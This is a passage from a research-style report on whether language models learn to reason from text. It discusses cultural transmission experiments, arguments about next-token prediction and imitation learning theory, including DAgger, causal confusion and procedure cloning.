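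Teaching did more to keep baskets from breaking. After the first generation, only one of the 50 baskets in the teaching chains broke, compared with 14 for emulation, 10 for imitation and 15 for people working alone. Six of the ten best final baskets also came from teaching chains. Zwirner and Thornton describe another experiment in which verbal teaching improved novices' stone toolmaking but imitation and emulation did not. Language models train on a lot of written teaching, so the results for emulation alone probably understate what a learner can get from text. But the learners in the basket experiment could handle the materials while they were being taught, which a model trained on text cannot do.

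Maxime Derex and colleagues asked in 2019 whether the people in such chains understand what they are improving. Participants tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Each weight had 12 possible positions, which gave 20,736 settings. Two things determine the speed. Weights near the axle make the wheel easier to spin, and an off-centre balance can give it a quicker start. These effects partly conflict, because moving weights outward to unbalance the wheel also makes it harder to spin.

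French students took part in fourteen chains of five. Each student had five trials, saw the wheel's speed after each one, and passed their last two settings and speeds to the next student. Their payment depended on both their own wheels and the next student's. Between the first and fifth students in the chains, the average speed on the last trial rose from 123.6 to 145.7 metres per hour, out of a possible 154 or so. That cut the wheel's time on the track from roughly 29 seconds to 25.

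After their trials, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference. Guessing would give 3.3 correct answers on average. The first generation averaged 4.6 and the fifth 4.5, so the students' understanding, as measured by this test, had not improved even though the wheels had improved a great deal.

In another 14 chains, each student could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters. The wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about keeping weights near the axle, 17 one about balance, 6 one that covered both, and 18 one that was irrelevant. Students whose theory covered only one of these factors mostly tried wheels that fitted it. They then did better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other. An explanation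 from someone who only partly understands something can narrow what the next person tries, and many written explanations are presumably like this.

In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin, who studies cultural evolution, praised the experiment but warned against reading too much into it. The students understood the problem imperfectly, but they did understand some of it, and they didn't move the weights at random. Derex and colleagues agree that good intuitions kept the students in promising parts of the range and probably sped up the improvement.

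The students also searched, in this report's sense of the word. They proposed settings, tested each one exactly by timing the wheel on the track, and kept the better ones. Much of the chain's improvement was stored in the settings passed from student to student. A language model trained on the final settings could reproduce a fast wheel without having done any of this searching. On a shorter track, the best setting might be different, because a quick start would probably matter more. The students, like the model, might not be able to predict the new setting, but they could find it by testing a few wheels.

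### Language models as cultural technologies

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, argue that a language model is best thought of as a cultural technology, like writing, print or a library. It gives people access to what others have written and helps pass that knowledge on. Cultural progress also needs innovation, which they define as getting new knowledge through contact with a changing world. They see models as excellent at imitation but poor at innovation, and propose using them to find out which abilities a learner can acquire from cultural transmission alone.

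In one of their tests, participants had to find a new use for a familiar object. For example, someone has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a mug sleeve and can choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The lid is associated with sleeves but doesn't help, while the pot would. The 42 children, aged three to seven, chose a functional object like the pot 85.2% of the time, and the 30 adults did so 95.7% of the time. Participants were also asked which object goes best with the usual tool, which in this example is the lid. Children chose correctly 88.4% of the time and adults 84.9%. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and an early Claude, were almost as good as people at matching associated objects but much worse at finding a substitute.

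The other test used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. Sometimes one blicket is enough, and sometimes the machine needs two together. Four-year-olds who played with the machine worked out which blocks were blickets. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to several models and asked the same questions, and the models struggled. The models had the same evidence as the children, so a lack of good experiments doesn't explain the difference. But the children could test a suspicion straight away by moving the blocks, while the models had to interpret trials that someone else had chosen. Some models cited the team's earlier papers on the detector as the source of their answers.

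These results are about models from 2023, and even then they couldn't establish what text can teach in principle, because a larger model trained on more text might have passed. A pass by a current model would be just as hard to interpret, because developers now add so much training by reward that success no longer shows what imitation alone can achieve. Yiu and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 also had some training on human ratings. Reward training has also helped models make discoveries of their own.

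One weakness of the library comparison is that a library returns only what someone has put in it. But the small model that Puduppully and colleagues trained on word problems answered most questions about quantities it had never been asked about in training. Yiu and colleagues accept that models can abstract from existing knowledge, so their distinction must depend on contact with the world, where children do have a large advantage. They describe children as curious, active and motivated from within. A toddler who copies an adult reaching for a cup already wants things and can reach for them, and gets wet if the cup tips over. Pretraining also supplies constant feedback, but only about whether a prediction matched the text. If an author wrote that a slow wheel was fast, training rewards the model for predicting "fast".

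In 2025, Gopnik and three co-authors from the social sciences and statistics restated this view in the journal *Science*, comparing large models to markets and bureaucracies as well as libraries. She also defends it in *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler.

In a later test, Yufei Tian and colleagues wrote more than 1,600 everyday problems that require using an object in an unusual way, and compared people's answers with those of models including GPT-4. The models attempted a wider range of problems than any one person could, but often proposed physically impossible actions. People did well only when they knew the kind of situation. A model that only matched associated words would be unlikely to attempt so many of the problems sensibly, but the models tested couldn't try a plan and see it fail.

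In 2025 Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues had language models run their own experiments on a text version of the blicket detector. The models reliably found the rule when any single blicket could activate the machine, but often missed it when the machine needed two together, even with equally good evidence. This held across model families and sizes. Adults make the same mistake, while earlier work by Gopnik and others had found preschoolers more open to the unusual rule. The models' answers resembled the adults' and not the children's, and GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models picked up this bias from text, nearly all of which adults wrote. The bias shrank considerably when the researchers had the models list possible rules and eliminate those that the results contradicted.

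## Must a good predictor of text reproduce the reasoning that produced it?

A language model's only feedback in pretraining is the prediction loss, so if it learns to reason at this stage, it must be because reasoning lowers that loss. Some researchers think models are bound to learn to reason as their predictions improve, because reliably predicting the result of a piece of reasoning requires some equivalent work. But that work may differ from the reasoning that produced the text, and a model can predict moderately well without doing it.

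### What lowers the loss

For a given opening of a text, let q(x) be how often token x really comes next, and p(x) the probability that the model gives it. The model's average loss is the cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x q(x)\log p(x) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The entropy H(q) is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because writers don't always continue in the same way. The second term measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when they match. Training can reduce only this term.

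Suppose a web page lists thousands of four-number puzzles, each followed by "possible" or "impossible", and half of them are possible. A model that gives both words a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 per puzzle. If it learns a rule of thumb that is right 80% of the time, and gives the rule's answer a probability of 0.8, its loss falls to 0.50. A model that works out every answer has a loss close to zero, because arithmetic determines each answer and so the entropy is zero. Reasoning therefore achieves a lower loss than the shortcut. But the shortcut achieves more than a quarter of the possible reduction in loss, and it may be much easier to learn.

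A lot of text offers no such gain. Wei (2024), in *Intuitions on Language Models*, describes next-word prediction as "extreme multi-task learning" and warns that many of the words are arbitrary. In one of his examples, "Biden married Neilia Hunter, a student", the model has to predict the comma, then "a", then "student". *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* (2026) adds that what people write depends on facts, goals and intentions that the preceding text doesn't contain. A model without access to a writer's intentions can do no better than match how often writers in general choose each continuation.

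### The detective's last page

The best-known argument that prediction leads to understanding comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist. He discussed it in March 2023 with Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, in a conversation transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). Sutskever described a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective is about to name the culprit, and the model has to predict the name. The better it predicts, Sutskever said, the better it understands the story. Huang added that this takes "a fair amount of reasoning". Sutskever replied that reasoning is not well defined, and that networks did better at it when they thought out loud.

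According to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), a report on Sutskever's conversation with Huang, Sutskever said the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". He made the same claim to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it. As evidence that text carries this kind of information, he told Huang that networks trained only on text learn that red is more like orange than like blue.

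Guessing evenly among ten suspects gives a loss of about 2.3 nats on the culprit's name, while a confident correct prediction gives a loss close to zero. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, the difference is about 0.00002 nats per token. A model could also achieve part of this reduction by using the conventions of the genre, for example by picking the suspect who seemed least likely.

The example also doesn't quite fit the claim about the process that produced the text. Many novelists choose the murderer first and then plant the clues. These novelists never deduced the name, so a model that deduces it from the clues is working in the opposite direction.

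### When predicting is harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) bases his whole argument on this difference in direction. (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models.) He was answering people who thought that a model trained on human text could never become more capable than the humans who wrote it. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes.

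Suppose the writer multiplies 89 by 97, a single multiplication, and writes 8633, 89, 97. A model that reads from left to right gets 8633 first and has to factor it to predict the other two numbers. The smaller factor can't be larger than the square root of 8633, which is about 92.9, so it must be one of the 24 primes up to 89. A model that uses only this fact, and divides its probability evenly among those primes, has a loss of 3.18 on the first factor. The last digit rules out 2 and 5 and the sum of the digits rules out 3, which lowers the loss to 3.04. Trying the first twelve primes lowers it to 2.48, and trying all of them lowers it to nearly zero. The second factor then takes a single division.

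On a long list of such products, a model that could test only a few primes would get some lines exactly right, and it would improve a little with every prime it added. Training could therefore reward even an incomplete search. But the writer never searched for factors, so the model would have learned a process that nobody used to produce the text. If the writer had put 89 and 97 before their product, the model would only have needed to multiply.

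Multiplying two large primes is quick, but factoring their product is so hard that encryption has long relied on it. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT to factor such products, but he uses the example to argue that a predictor may need more ability than the writer had. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a less mathematical example, in which doctors write notes about patients with a new disease. The doctors can record what happens without understanding the disease, but a model predicting their notes would do better if it understood it.

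Yudkowsky extends the argument to mistakes, arguing that a predictor has to anticipate errors that a person simply makes. He compares the predictor to an actress who can play a person's errors without being equally prone to them. He also points out that people may spend hours on a text, whereas the model has to predict each token with a fixed number of layers of computation. He concludes that GPT's training task is harder than being a human, which he calls a "naked mathematical truth", and that it would be surprising if GPT ended up thinking as humans do.

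This argument shows that a model can predict human text better by doing computations that no human writer carried out, so the writers' ability doesn't limit the model's. But it also implies that a model could become very good at predicting text without thinking the way the writers did.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, titotal disputed the claim that there is no limit, arguing that a model trained on human chess games would learn how humans play and would lose badly to a program designed to win. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome before the events that led to it. If the game records name the winner first, a user can begin with a line saying that White wins, and a good enough predictor will produce the moves that such a game would contain. This should help, but perhaps less than Shlomi suggests, because White can also win when Black blunders,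 so a win for White is only partial evidence that White played well.

### From the ideal predictor to the trained one

Jan Kulveit made the most detailed criticism in those comments. He agreed that predicting the internet can require more than human intelligence, but rejected the comparison with being human. He argued that brains also predict their sensory input, and that doing so perfectly would be about as hard as predicting all text perfectly. Neither brains nor networks come close to perfect prediction. Both have limited resources, and what they learn depends on where those resources reduce error the most.

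We can therefore infer little about what a learner will do from the ideal solution to its task. Kulveit notes that some people try to predict lottery numbers, and we learn little about them from the fact that the task is impossible. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made a similar point with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption. If training produces a player that wins a third of the time, the difficulty of perfect play is irrelevant, because anyone can do that well by guessing.

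*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where one reader defended it against Kulveit. The reader took the post to be about the direction in which training pushes a model that already predicts as well as a human, which makes the perfect predictor irrelevant. That is a fair defence of the claim that there is no limit at the human level, but it doesn't show how far training gets in that direction. The GPT-4o and Claude models tested by Xiang and colleagues couldn't simplify an algebraic expression when they had to answer immediately, although doing so would have lowered the loss on every such passage in training.

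Kulveit's argument from limited resources also suggests that a model would copy the writer's process when doing so takes the fewest resources to predict the result. For example, if a pupil adds correctly but always forgets to carry, and so writes 47+38=75, the simplest way to predict the pupil's sums is to add without carrying. Kulveit says that emulating the process is often the simplest way to predict systematic errors like this, but that random slips are not worth the effort of predicting.

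Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would write, or *via* predicting it. For example, a model could predict the outcome of a news story directly, or it could predict what a person would write while thinking the story through step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from having learned human steps, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons as when a human takes them. Christiano expected both kinds of thinking and thought that the balance had to be found by experiment. Models that answer better after writing out their steps fit the *via* description, at least in part.

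In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed that a model like GPT is best understood as a simulator. On this view, training produces something like a law of physics for text, which applies anew at every token. The simulated people who appear in the text may have goals and reason about how to reach them, but the rule that generates them has no such goals. This would explain why the same model can give a poor answer to a question asked on its own and a good one when the prompt describes an expert at work. Sutskever used the same idea when Patel suggested that prediction could at most match human performance. He replied that one could ask a good enough model what a person of exceptional insight would do, even if no such person existed.

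Yudkowsky ends by saying that GPTs are predictors, not imitators or simulators. In the primes example, though, a predictor and a simulator would do nearly the same thing. Simulating the writer's steps in order doesn't factor 8633, because the writer started with the primes and multiplied them. A simulator would have to search through many possible writers, each with a different pair of primes, for the one whose product is 8633.

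None of these labels describes the computation inside a network. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares the training objective to evolution. Natural selection favoured brains that helped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing arithmetic is thinking about numbers. Alexander also describes Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will end. The network represents the position in the line as a point on a curve in a six-dimensional space, and rotates such curves to compare quantities. The loss rewarded correct line breaks but did not specify this method.

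### A machine that answers without thinking

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that could hold an hour's conversation by looking everything up. Programmers first write down every conversation of that length in which one side's replies are sensible. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. The machine could reply sensibly to anything, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it shows is the programmers'.

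Block also imagines a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones seems to play brilliantly, but the grandmasters choose all the moves. A language model that repeated stored answers would be in a similar position, since the people who wrote the answers had already done the reasoning.

The table would be too large to build. Block assumed 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences in an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) calculated that about fifty exchanges, with longer messages drawn mainly from the 10,000 most common words, would require 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries. But Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, because he was showing that what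 a system does can never by itself prove that it is intelligent.

McDermott objects that programmers need not have filled in the table, because someone could in principle automatically convert a program that models a human mind into a table of all its replies. If the original program was intelligent, he argues, we can't assume that the table isn't. This may matter for what we mean by intelligence, but the table's machinery still only matches the conversation so far against its records. It doesn't search by comparing possible replies with a goal, as the original program may have done.

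*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies differently, arguing that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes. An hour of conversation might reveal that lack, but a correct answer to a factoring problem can't, because every successful method gives the same answer. A model asked to factor 8633 could have memorized the answer, 89 and 97. It could divide by the primes in order. Or it could use Pierre de Fermat's method, which looks for a square that exceeds the number by another square. Here 93² is 8649, which exceeds 8633 by 16, or 4², so the factors are 93−4 and 93+4.

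All three methods give the same output and can have the same loss, but the two calculations take different amounts of work. Fermat's method succeeds here at the first attempt, while trial division reaches 89 only at the 24th prime. For 8617, which is 7×1231, trial division needs four primes and Fermat's method needs 527 attempts. If a model had limited computation, researchers might be able to infer which method it used from its failures, but not from its correct answers.

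### Limited memory and changing goals

Real networks have limited memory, which restricts how large a table of answers they can store. For puzzles with four numbers from 1 to 13, there are 1,820 possible sets, so a table covering every target from 1 to 100 needs 182,000 entries. A modern network could probably memorize that. With six numbers from 1 to 100 and targets up to 1,000, the table needs about 1.6 trillion entries. A program that searches for the answer is about the same length for both problems. Varied problems and limited memory therefore favour a general procedure, which lets a network predict answers it had no room to store.

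A system that doesn't store a complete table of conversations need not use a general method, because many designs lie between the two. Block suggested a hybrid that would converse only as well as most people, using a fairly small number of stored conversations and a "bag of tricks". He thought that tricks could only postpone the point at which the table became too large, but that this might be enough for ordinary conversation. McDermott doubts it, and says that no one has shown how to shrink the table substantially without solving the hard problems of AI. People who suspect that language models are collections of shortcuts in effect agree with Block about what tricks can achieve.

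The four-number puzzle has 3,888 sequences of moves, and a network that has to produce its first token at once can't search through them one by one in a few dozen layers. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, the AI pioneers whom Block quotes, saw the central task of intelligence as preventing search from growing out of control. A network has limited serial steps as well as limited memory, so the solution that uses the least of both may be to estimate well which moves are promising, with little or no checking.

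Whether a learned procedure is retargetable depends on how the goals vary in training. If every puzzle has the target 24, the network can build that number into its rules, and the loss gives it no reason to keep the goal separate from the method. If the target varies independently of the numbers, a hundred targets make a lookup table a hundred times larger, while a search needs only one more input. Fifty solutions with the same four numbers and different targets would probably do more to make a model retargetable than fifty solutions for 24, but worked examples on the web seldom come in such sets.

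Even then, training pushes a network towards a general method only through the problems in the training text. Two networks can have the same loss on all of those problems and behave differently when someone asks for a target that none of the problems used. Sutskever, whose detective story is the standard argument for prediction, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalize far worse than people.

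## What does imitation learning theory say about copying actions without their reasons?

In pretraining, a language model predicts the next token of a text that someone else wrote. When it generates text, it continues from its own tokens, including any mistakes. Roboticists met the same difficulty when they trained machines to copy recorded human behaviour. Much of the theory of imitation learning concerns the difference between predicting what a demonstrator will do and acting in the demonstrator's place.

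Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. Developers record what a demonstrator saw at each moment (the state) and what the demonstrator did (the action), then train a network to predict the action from the state. The recordings leave out the demonstrator's reasons. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) explain in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that next-token prediction is a special case of behavioural cloning, in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

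### How small errors compound

Suppose a model trained to copy a human driver chooses the wrong action with probability ε at each step of a recorded journey. When the model drives the car itself, one mistake takes the car towards the verge. The human rarely drove there, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back, and the model's next action is more likely to be wrong too. In the worst case, the model never recovers, and a mistake spoils every remaining step. In a task of T steps, a mistake can happen at any step with probability of about ε and spoils about T/2 steps on average, so the expected number of bad steps is about T²ε/2.

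Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a general bound of this kind in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where J is the total expected cost, π̂ is the learner, π\* is the demonstrator and each step costs between 0 and 1. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows an extra cost of 10, or ten completely bad steps in a hundred. (The driver who never recovers would average about 4.9.) If the cost grew only as Tε, it would be 0.1.

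Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to get linear growth. The learner drives, and the demonstrator says what they would have done in each state the learner reached. Developers add these answers to the training data, retrain the learner and repeat. The data now include the car near the verge and the right way to steer from there. If ε is the error rate on the learner's own states, the extra loss is at most uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1, the bound in the example is 0.1. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u may be as large as T, which makes the growth quadratic again. An error rate of 0.001 may also be harder to reach on the learner's own states, which are messier than the demonstrator's.

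Most published text, like a recording of good driving, contains few mistakes, so a model that writes 7×8=54 has seen few examples of how to notice the error and go back. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies DAgger to models that carry out long software tasks, with a teacher model sharing the work and supplying corrections. The resulting 4-billion- and 8-billion-weight models did better than models trained by supervised fine-tuning or a common form of reinforcement learning, and became better at recovering from errors.

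*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) objects that DAgger treats the teacher as always correct, although a teacher model can be wrong. It also points out that many actions can be judged right or wrong only much later. This second objection is serious for any task that involves search. In the four-number puzzle, for example, nobody can tell that 8+7 is a bad first step without trying the steps that could follow, or at least estimating well where they lead.

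### When the quadratic penalty disappears

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that behavioural cloning can achieve linear instead of quadratic growth without any corrections. Their result holds when training uses the same logarithmic loss as language models, the network uses the same weights at every step and can represent the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, and the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state.

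Their proof replaces the error rate per step with the chance that the learner departs from the demonstrator anywhere in the sequence. Until the first departure, the two are in the same states, so this chance is the same whether the learner or the demonstrator chooses the actions. Under the four conditions, it shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows and does not increase with the length of the task. A departure can lead to errors on at most T steps, so the total error grows only in proportion to T. Ross and Bagnell's bound is still correct, but it treats ε as fixed. In effect, Foster and colleagues showed that ε can fall as demonstrations get longer, because longer ones contain more evidence about the demonstrator. In this setting, even live corrections can't improve on this result in general.

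Two of the conditions are doubtful for text. Different people continue the same passage in different ways, and when a demonstrator varies like this, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. A network may also be unable to represent what people do. Length made little difference when Foster and colleagues trained networks to imitate a simulated walker and a player of an Atari game. But when they trained networks to close a series of brackets in the right order, performance fell as the sequences got longer, apparently because a more complex network was needed.

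Rohatgi and colleagues studied networks that cannot represent their source. The trained model's error can then exceed that of the best available model by a factor proportional to the length, and no loss that adds up errors token by token avoids this. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, found an efficient algorithm that reduces the factor to the square root of the length for a simple class of models. For 100 tokens, the factor falls from roughly 100 to roughly 10, ignoring constants. They also proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm restricted to the same class can do better in general.

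This growth comes from limits on what the model can represent, not from slips. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, a single adjustable number has to serve both common sequences and a rare kind. Setting it to suit the rare kind lowers the loss on every token of those sequences, and over a long sequence these reductions outweigh the added loss on the common ones. Training therefore fits the rare sequences and makes the model noticeably worse at generating the common ones. These are worst cases for models far simpler than a language model, so we can't use them to estimate how fast a real model's errors grow. They do show how much error growth can depend on whether the learner can represent the demonstrator, which is hardest to assume when the text took its author hours to work out.

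### Copying an effect instead of a cause

A cloned learner can also act for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, in which two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets images of only the road, while the other's images also include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking so well that the second network can score well on the recordings without responding to pedestrians. When this network drives, it brakes only if the light is on, but the light comes on only if it brakes, so it doesn't stop for pedestrians.

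The same thing happened in practice when de Haan and colleagues trained a network to imitate players of the video game Pong. Adding a number to the screen to show the player's previous action made the network predict held-out play more accurately but play worse. They also cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and others. A network given the car's recent path had a lower prediction error than one without it (0.834 against 0.989), but it covered little more than half the distance and had about twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely. A lower loss on the demonstrator's data therefore doesn't guarantee better behaviour, which weakens the argument that a model must come to reason as its predictions improve.

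De Haan and colleagues' solution was to train one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then find which subset led to good driving. They found it either by letting versions with different inputs drive or by asking the demonstrator about states where the versions disagreed. Both methods need information beyond the recordings. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses a record of where the demonstrator was looking as a clue to their reasons. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists related failures, such as a cloned driver that stays stopped because stopped cars in the recordings usually stayed stopped. It concludes that each failure has so far needed its own fix or expensive help from an expert.

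A written solution can contain something like the brake light. Suppose it begins, "Notice that 7×8 is close to 50." The author wrote this because they had already solved the puzzle. The sentence makes the remaining lines easy to predict, so a model can get most of them right without learning how to choose the product. On a new puzzle, the model has to write the first sentence itself. Training also rewards it for predicting that sentence, but only a few tokens involve the choice of product, and those are the hardest to predict.

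### When the demonstrator knew more

In the driving example, both the driver and the learner could see the pedestrian. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) considers demonstrators who act on information the learner never sees. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells the demonstrator where the prize is, and the demonstrator always opens that box. The learner sees only which box the demonstrator opens and what is inside. It correctly learns that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize.

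When the learner plays the game itself, it picks a box at random and confidently expects a prize. It gets one half the time. Let θ be the location of the prize and a the choice of box. The two ways of predicting the outcome are

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta \mid a) = 1,$$

$$P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

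The first formula treats the choice as evidence about where the prize is, which makes sense only if the chooser knew. In the second, do(a) means that the learner chose without knowing, so the choice doesn't change the probabilities for θ. Using the first formula for one's own actions is a mistake that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

They also simulated a gambling game with five options, in which the demonstrator chose the best one 60% of the time. A learner that treated its own past choices as evidence tended to repeat them, and in two of three runs it settled mostly on a wrong option. A learner that treated them as uninformed choices explored more and ended up favouring the best option in all three runs.

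More demonstrations don't remove this error, because they all come from someone who knew θ. It can be removed by having a demonstrator who knows θ say, after each of the learner's own actions, what they would do next. This resembles DAgger, except that a learner that already predicted the demonstrator perfectly would still need these corrections, though it would gain little from DAgger. The error also becomes small if later observations reveal the hidden information. Otherwise, in Ortega and colleagues' words, "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions".

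Authors often know things that their text doesn't show. A chemist writes that a sample lost 4.2 grams on heating, having read the number off a scale. A model can learn from many such reports which numbers are plausible and how chemists discuss them. If it then writes its own report, it may produce a plausible number and explain it as though somebody had measured it. No amount of reasoning about the text would recover the real measurement.

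An unseen calculation is different, because the problem itself determines the result. Published solutions to the four-number puzzle nearly always start with a step that works, since the author chose it after finding the answer. In training text, a first step of 8+7 is therefore strong evidence that 15 leads to the target. A model that writes 8+7 as a guess and then treats it as the same evidence will carry on from 15 towards 50, which it can reach only by getting the arithmetic wrong. A model that could do the search itself would not be misled, because it could work out everything the author knew from the four numbers and the target. Imitation can therefore succeed when the author left out a calculation, if the learner can redo it, but when the author left out an experiment, the learner has to run one.

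### Copying the procedure

If the demonstrator is a computer program, developers can record the calculation as well as the result. Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, tried this with a program that finds its way through mazes by breadth-first search. The program spreads out from its position in all directions, one square at a time, until it reaches the goal, and then traces the path back to find the best first move. Behavioural cloning keeps only the maze s and the move a. Procedure cloning also keeps a snapshot of the search after each step, x₀, x₁, …, x_L, and trains the network to predict all of them before the move:

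$$p(a, x \mid s) = p(a \mid x, s)\,\prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p(x_\ell \mid x_{<\ell}, s)\; p(x_0 \mid s).$$

At test time the network sees only the maze. It generates its own snapshots of the search and takes the move from the last one. It always reached the goal in the larger mazes with new layouts, while the behavioural clone never did. The clone succeeded in nearly all of its training mazes, so it had enough capacity but had learned nothing that carried over to new layouts. Yang and colleagues also trained a network to predict the snapshots as a side task while choosing its move directly from the maze. This helped in the smaller mazes but not in the larger ones, where the network had to compute its move from the search.

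Mazes suit this method unusually well because each snapshot follows from the one before by a simple local rule, and Yang and colleagues chose a network that applies the same learned step repeatedly. The gain was smaller when two robot arms had to sweep particles into bowls. The method scored 83.9%, against 78.2% for the best earlier one, and the only intermediate record was the next position for the arms. In a set of small video games, the researchers recorded a search program's final plan but not the branches it had rejected, so the network copied the result of the search. The network still did better than the search program when the games became harder or less predictable.

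Yang and colleagues note that procedure cloning takes extra computation and that somebody has to decide how to encode the steps. A bigger problem is that nobody can directly record what people think. *Thought Cloning* (2023) proposes using what people say aloud while they act, but tests the idea only with artificial thoughts in a simple simulated world. The method did better there than behavioural cloning, including on unfamiliar tasks. Other researchers have trained language models on written records of search.

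### How an imitator can beat everyone it copied

In the dispute over Yudkowsky's essay, titotal predicted that a model trained on human chess games would learn only how humans play. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested a similar case in *Transcendence* by training small language models on the moves of games from the chess site Lichess, limiting each model to players up to a certain rating. The models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, but the model limited to 1500 did not surpass its players.

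The improvement depends on temperature, a setting that controls how a program picks from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each move with the probability the model gives it. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable move. Suppose that in some position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise blunders, but the blunders differ from player to player, and no single blunder accounts for more than 15% of moves. A perfect imitator gives the best move a probability of 40%, so at a temperature of 1 it plays no better than the people it copied. Near 0, it almost always plays the best move, because it is in effect taking a vote among the players, and the best move gets the most votes.

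Zhang and colleagues proved that in their idealized setting a model can't beat its best demonstrator without lowering the temperature, because its expected score is otherwise the average of the demonstrators' scores. For a model trained on games by players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess program's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from large improvements in a few positions, presumably those where a weak player is likely to blunder. Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote among the players, so it can't remove errors they share. The games of players rated up to 1500 were less varied, which Zhang and colleagues think is why the model trained on them didn't outperform those players.

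None of this requires a new reasoning process. The players had already found the good moves, and the model only had to predict which move was the most common. Most positions after about the fifteenth move occur only once in the data, so the model couldn't just count the moves played in each position and must have generalized from similar ones. But it could do that without comparing possible continuations against a goal. Zhang and colleagues say they found no evidence of "novel abstract reasoning". A model that outperforms its demonstrators may be searching, but its higher score isn't enough to establish that.

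*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to language models, using invented facts and simulated experts. When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and were wrong about the rest in different ways, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. When experts share misconceptions, the model can still learn each topic from those who know it if the experts write mainly about what they know. In that setting, it reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

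In the hardest test, the model had to draw conclusions that no expert could, because one expert knew the first fact needed and another knew the second. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names and relations tend to occur together. When it wrote down the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60% right. This is closer to reasoning than a majority vote, since the model reached conclusions that were in nobody's writing. But the training text included 80,000 examples of experts combining two facts of their own, so the model was applying a demonstrated method to new material. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", which presumably means finding a method that none of the experts had shown.

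## Can a network trained only on answers come to search internally?

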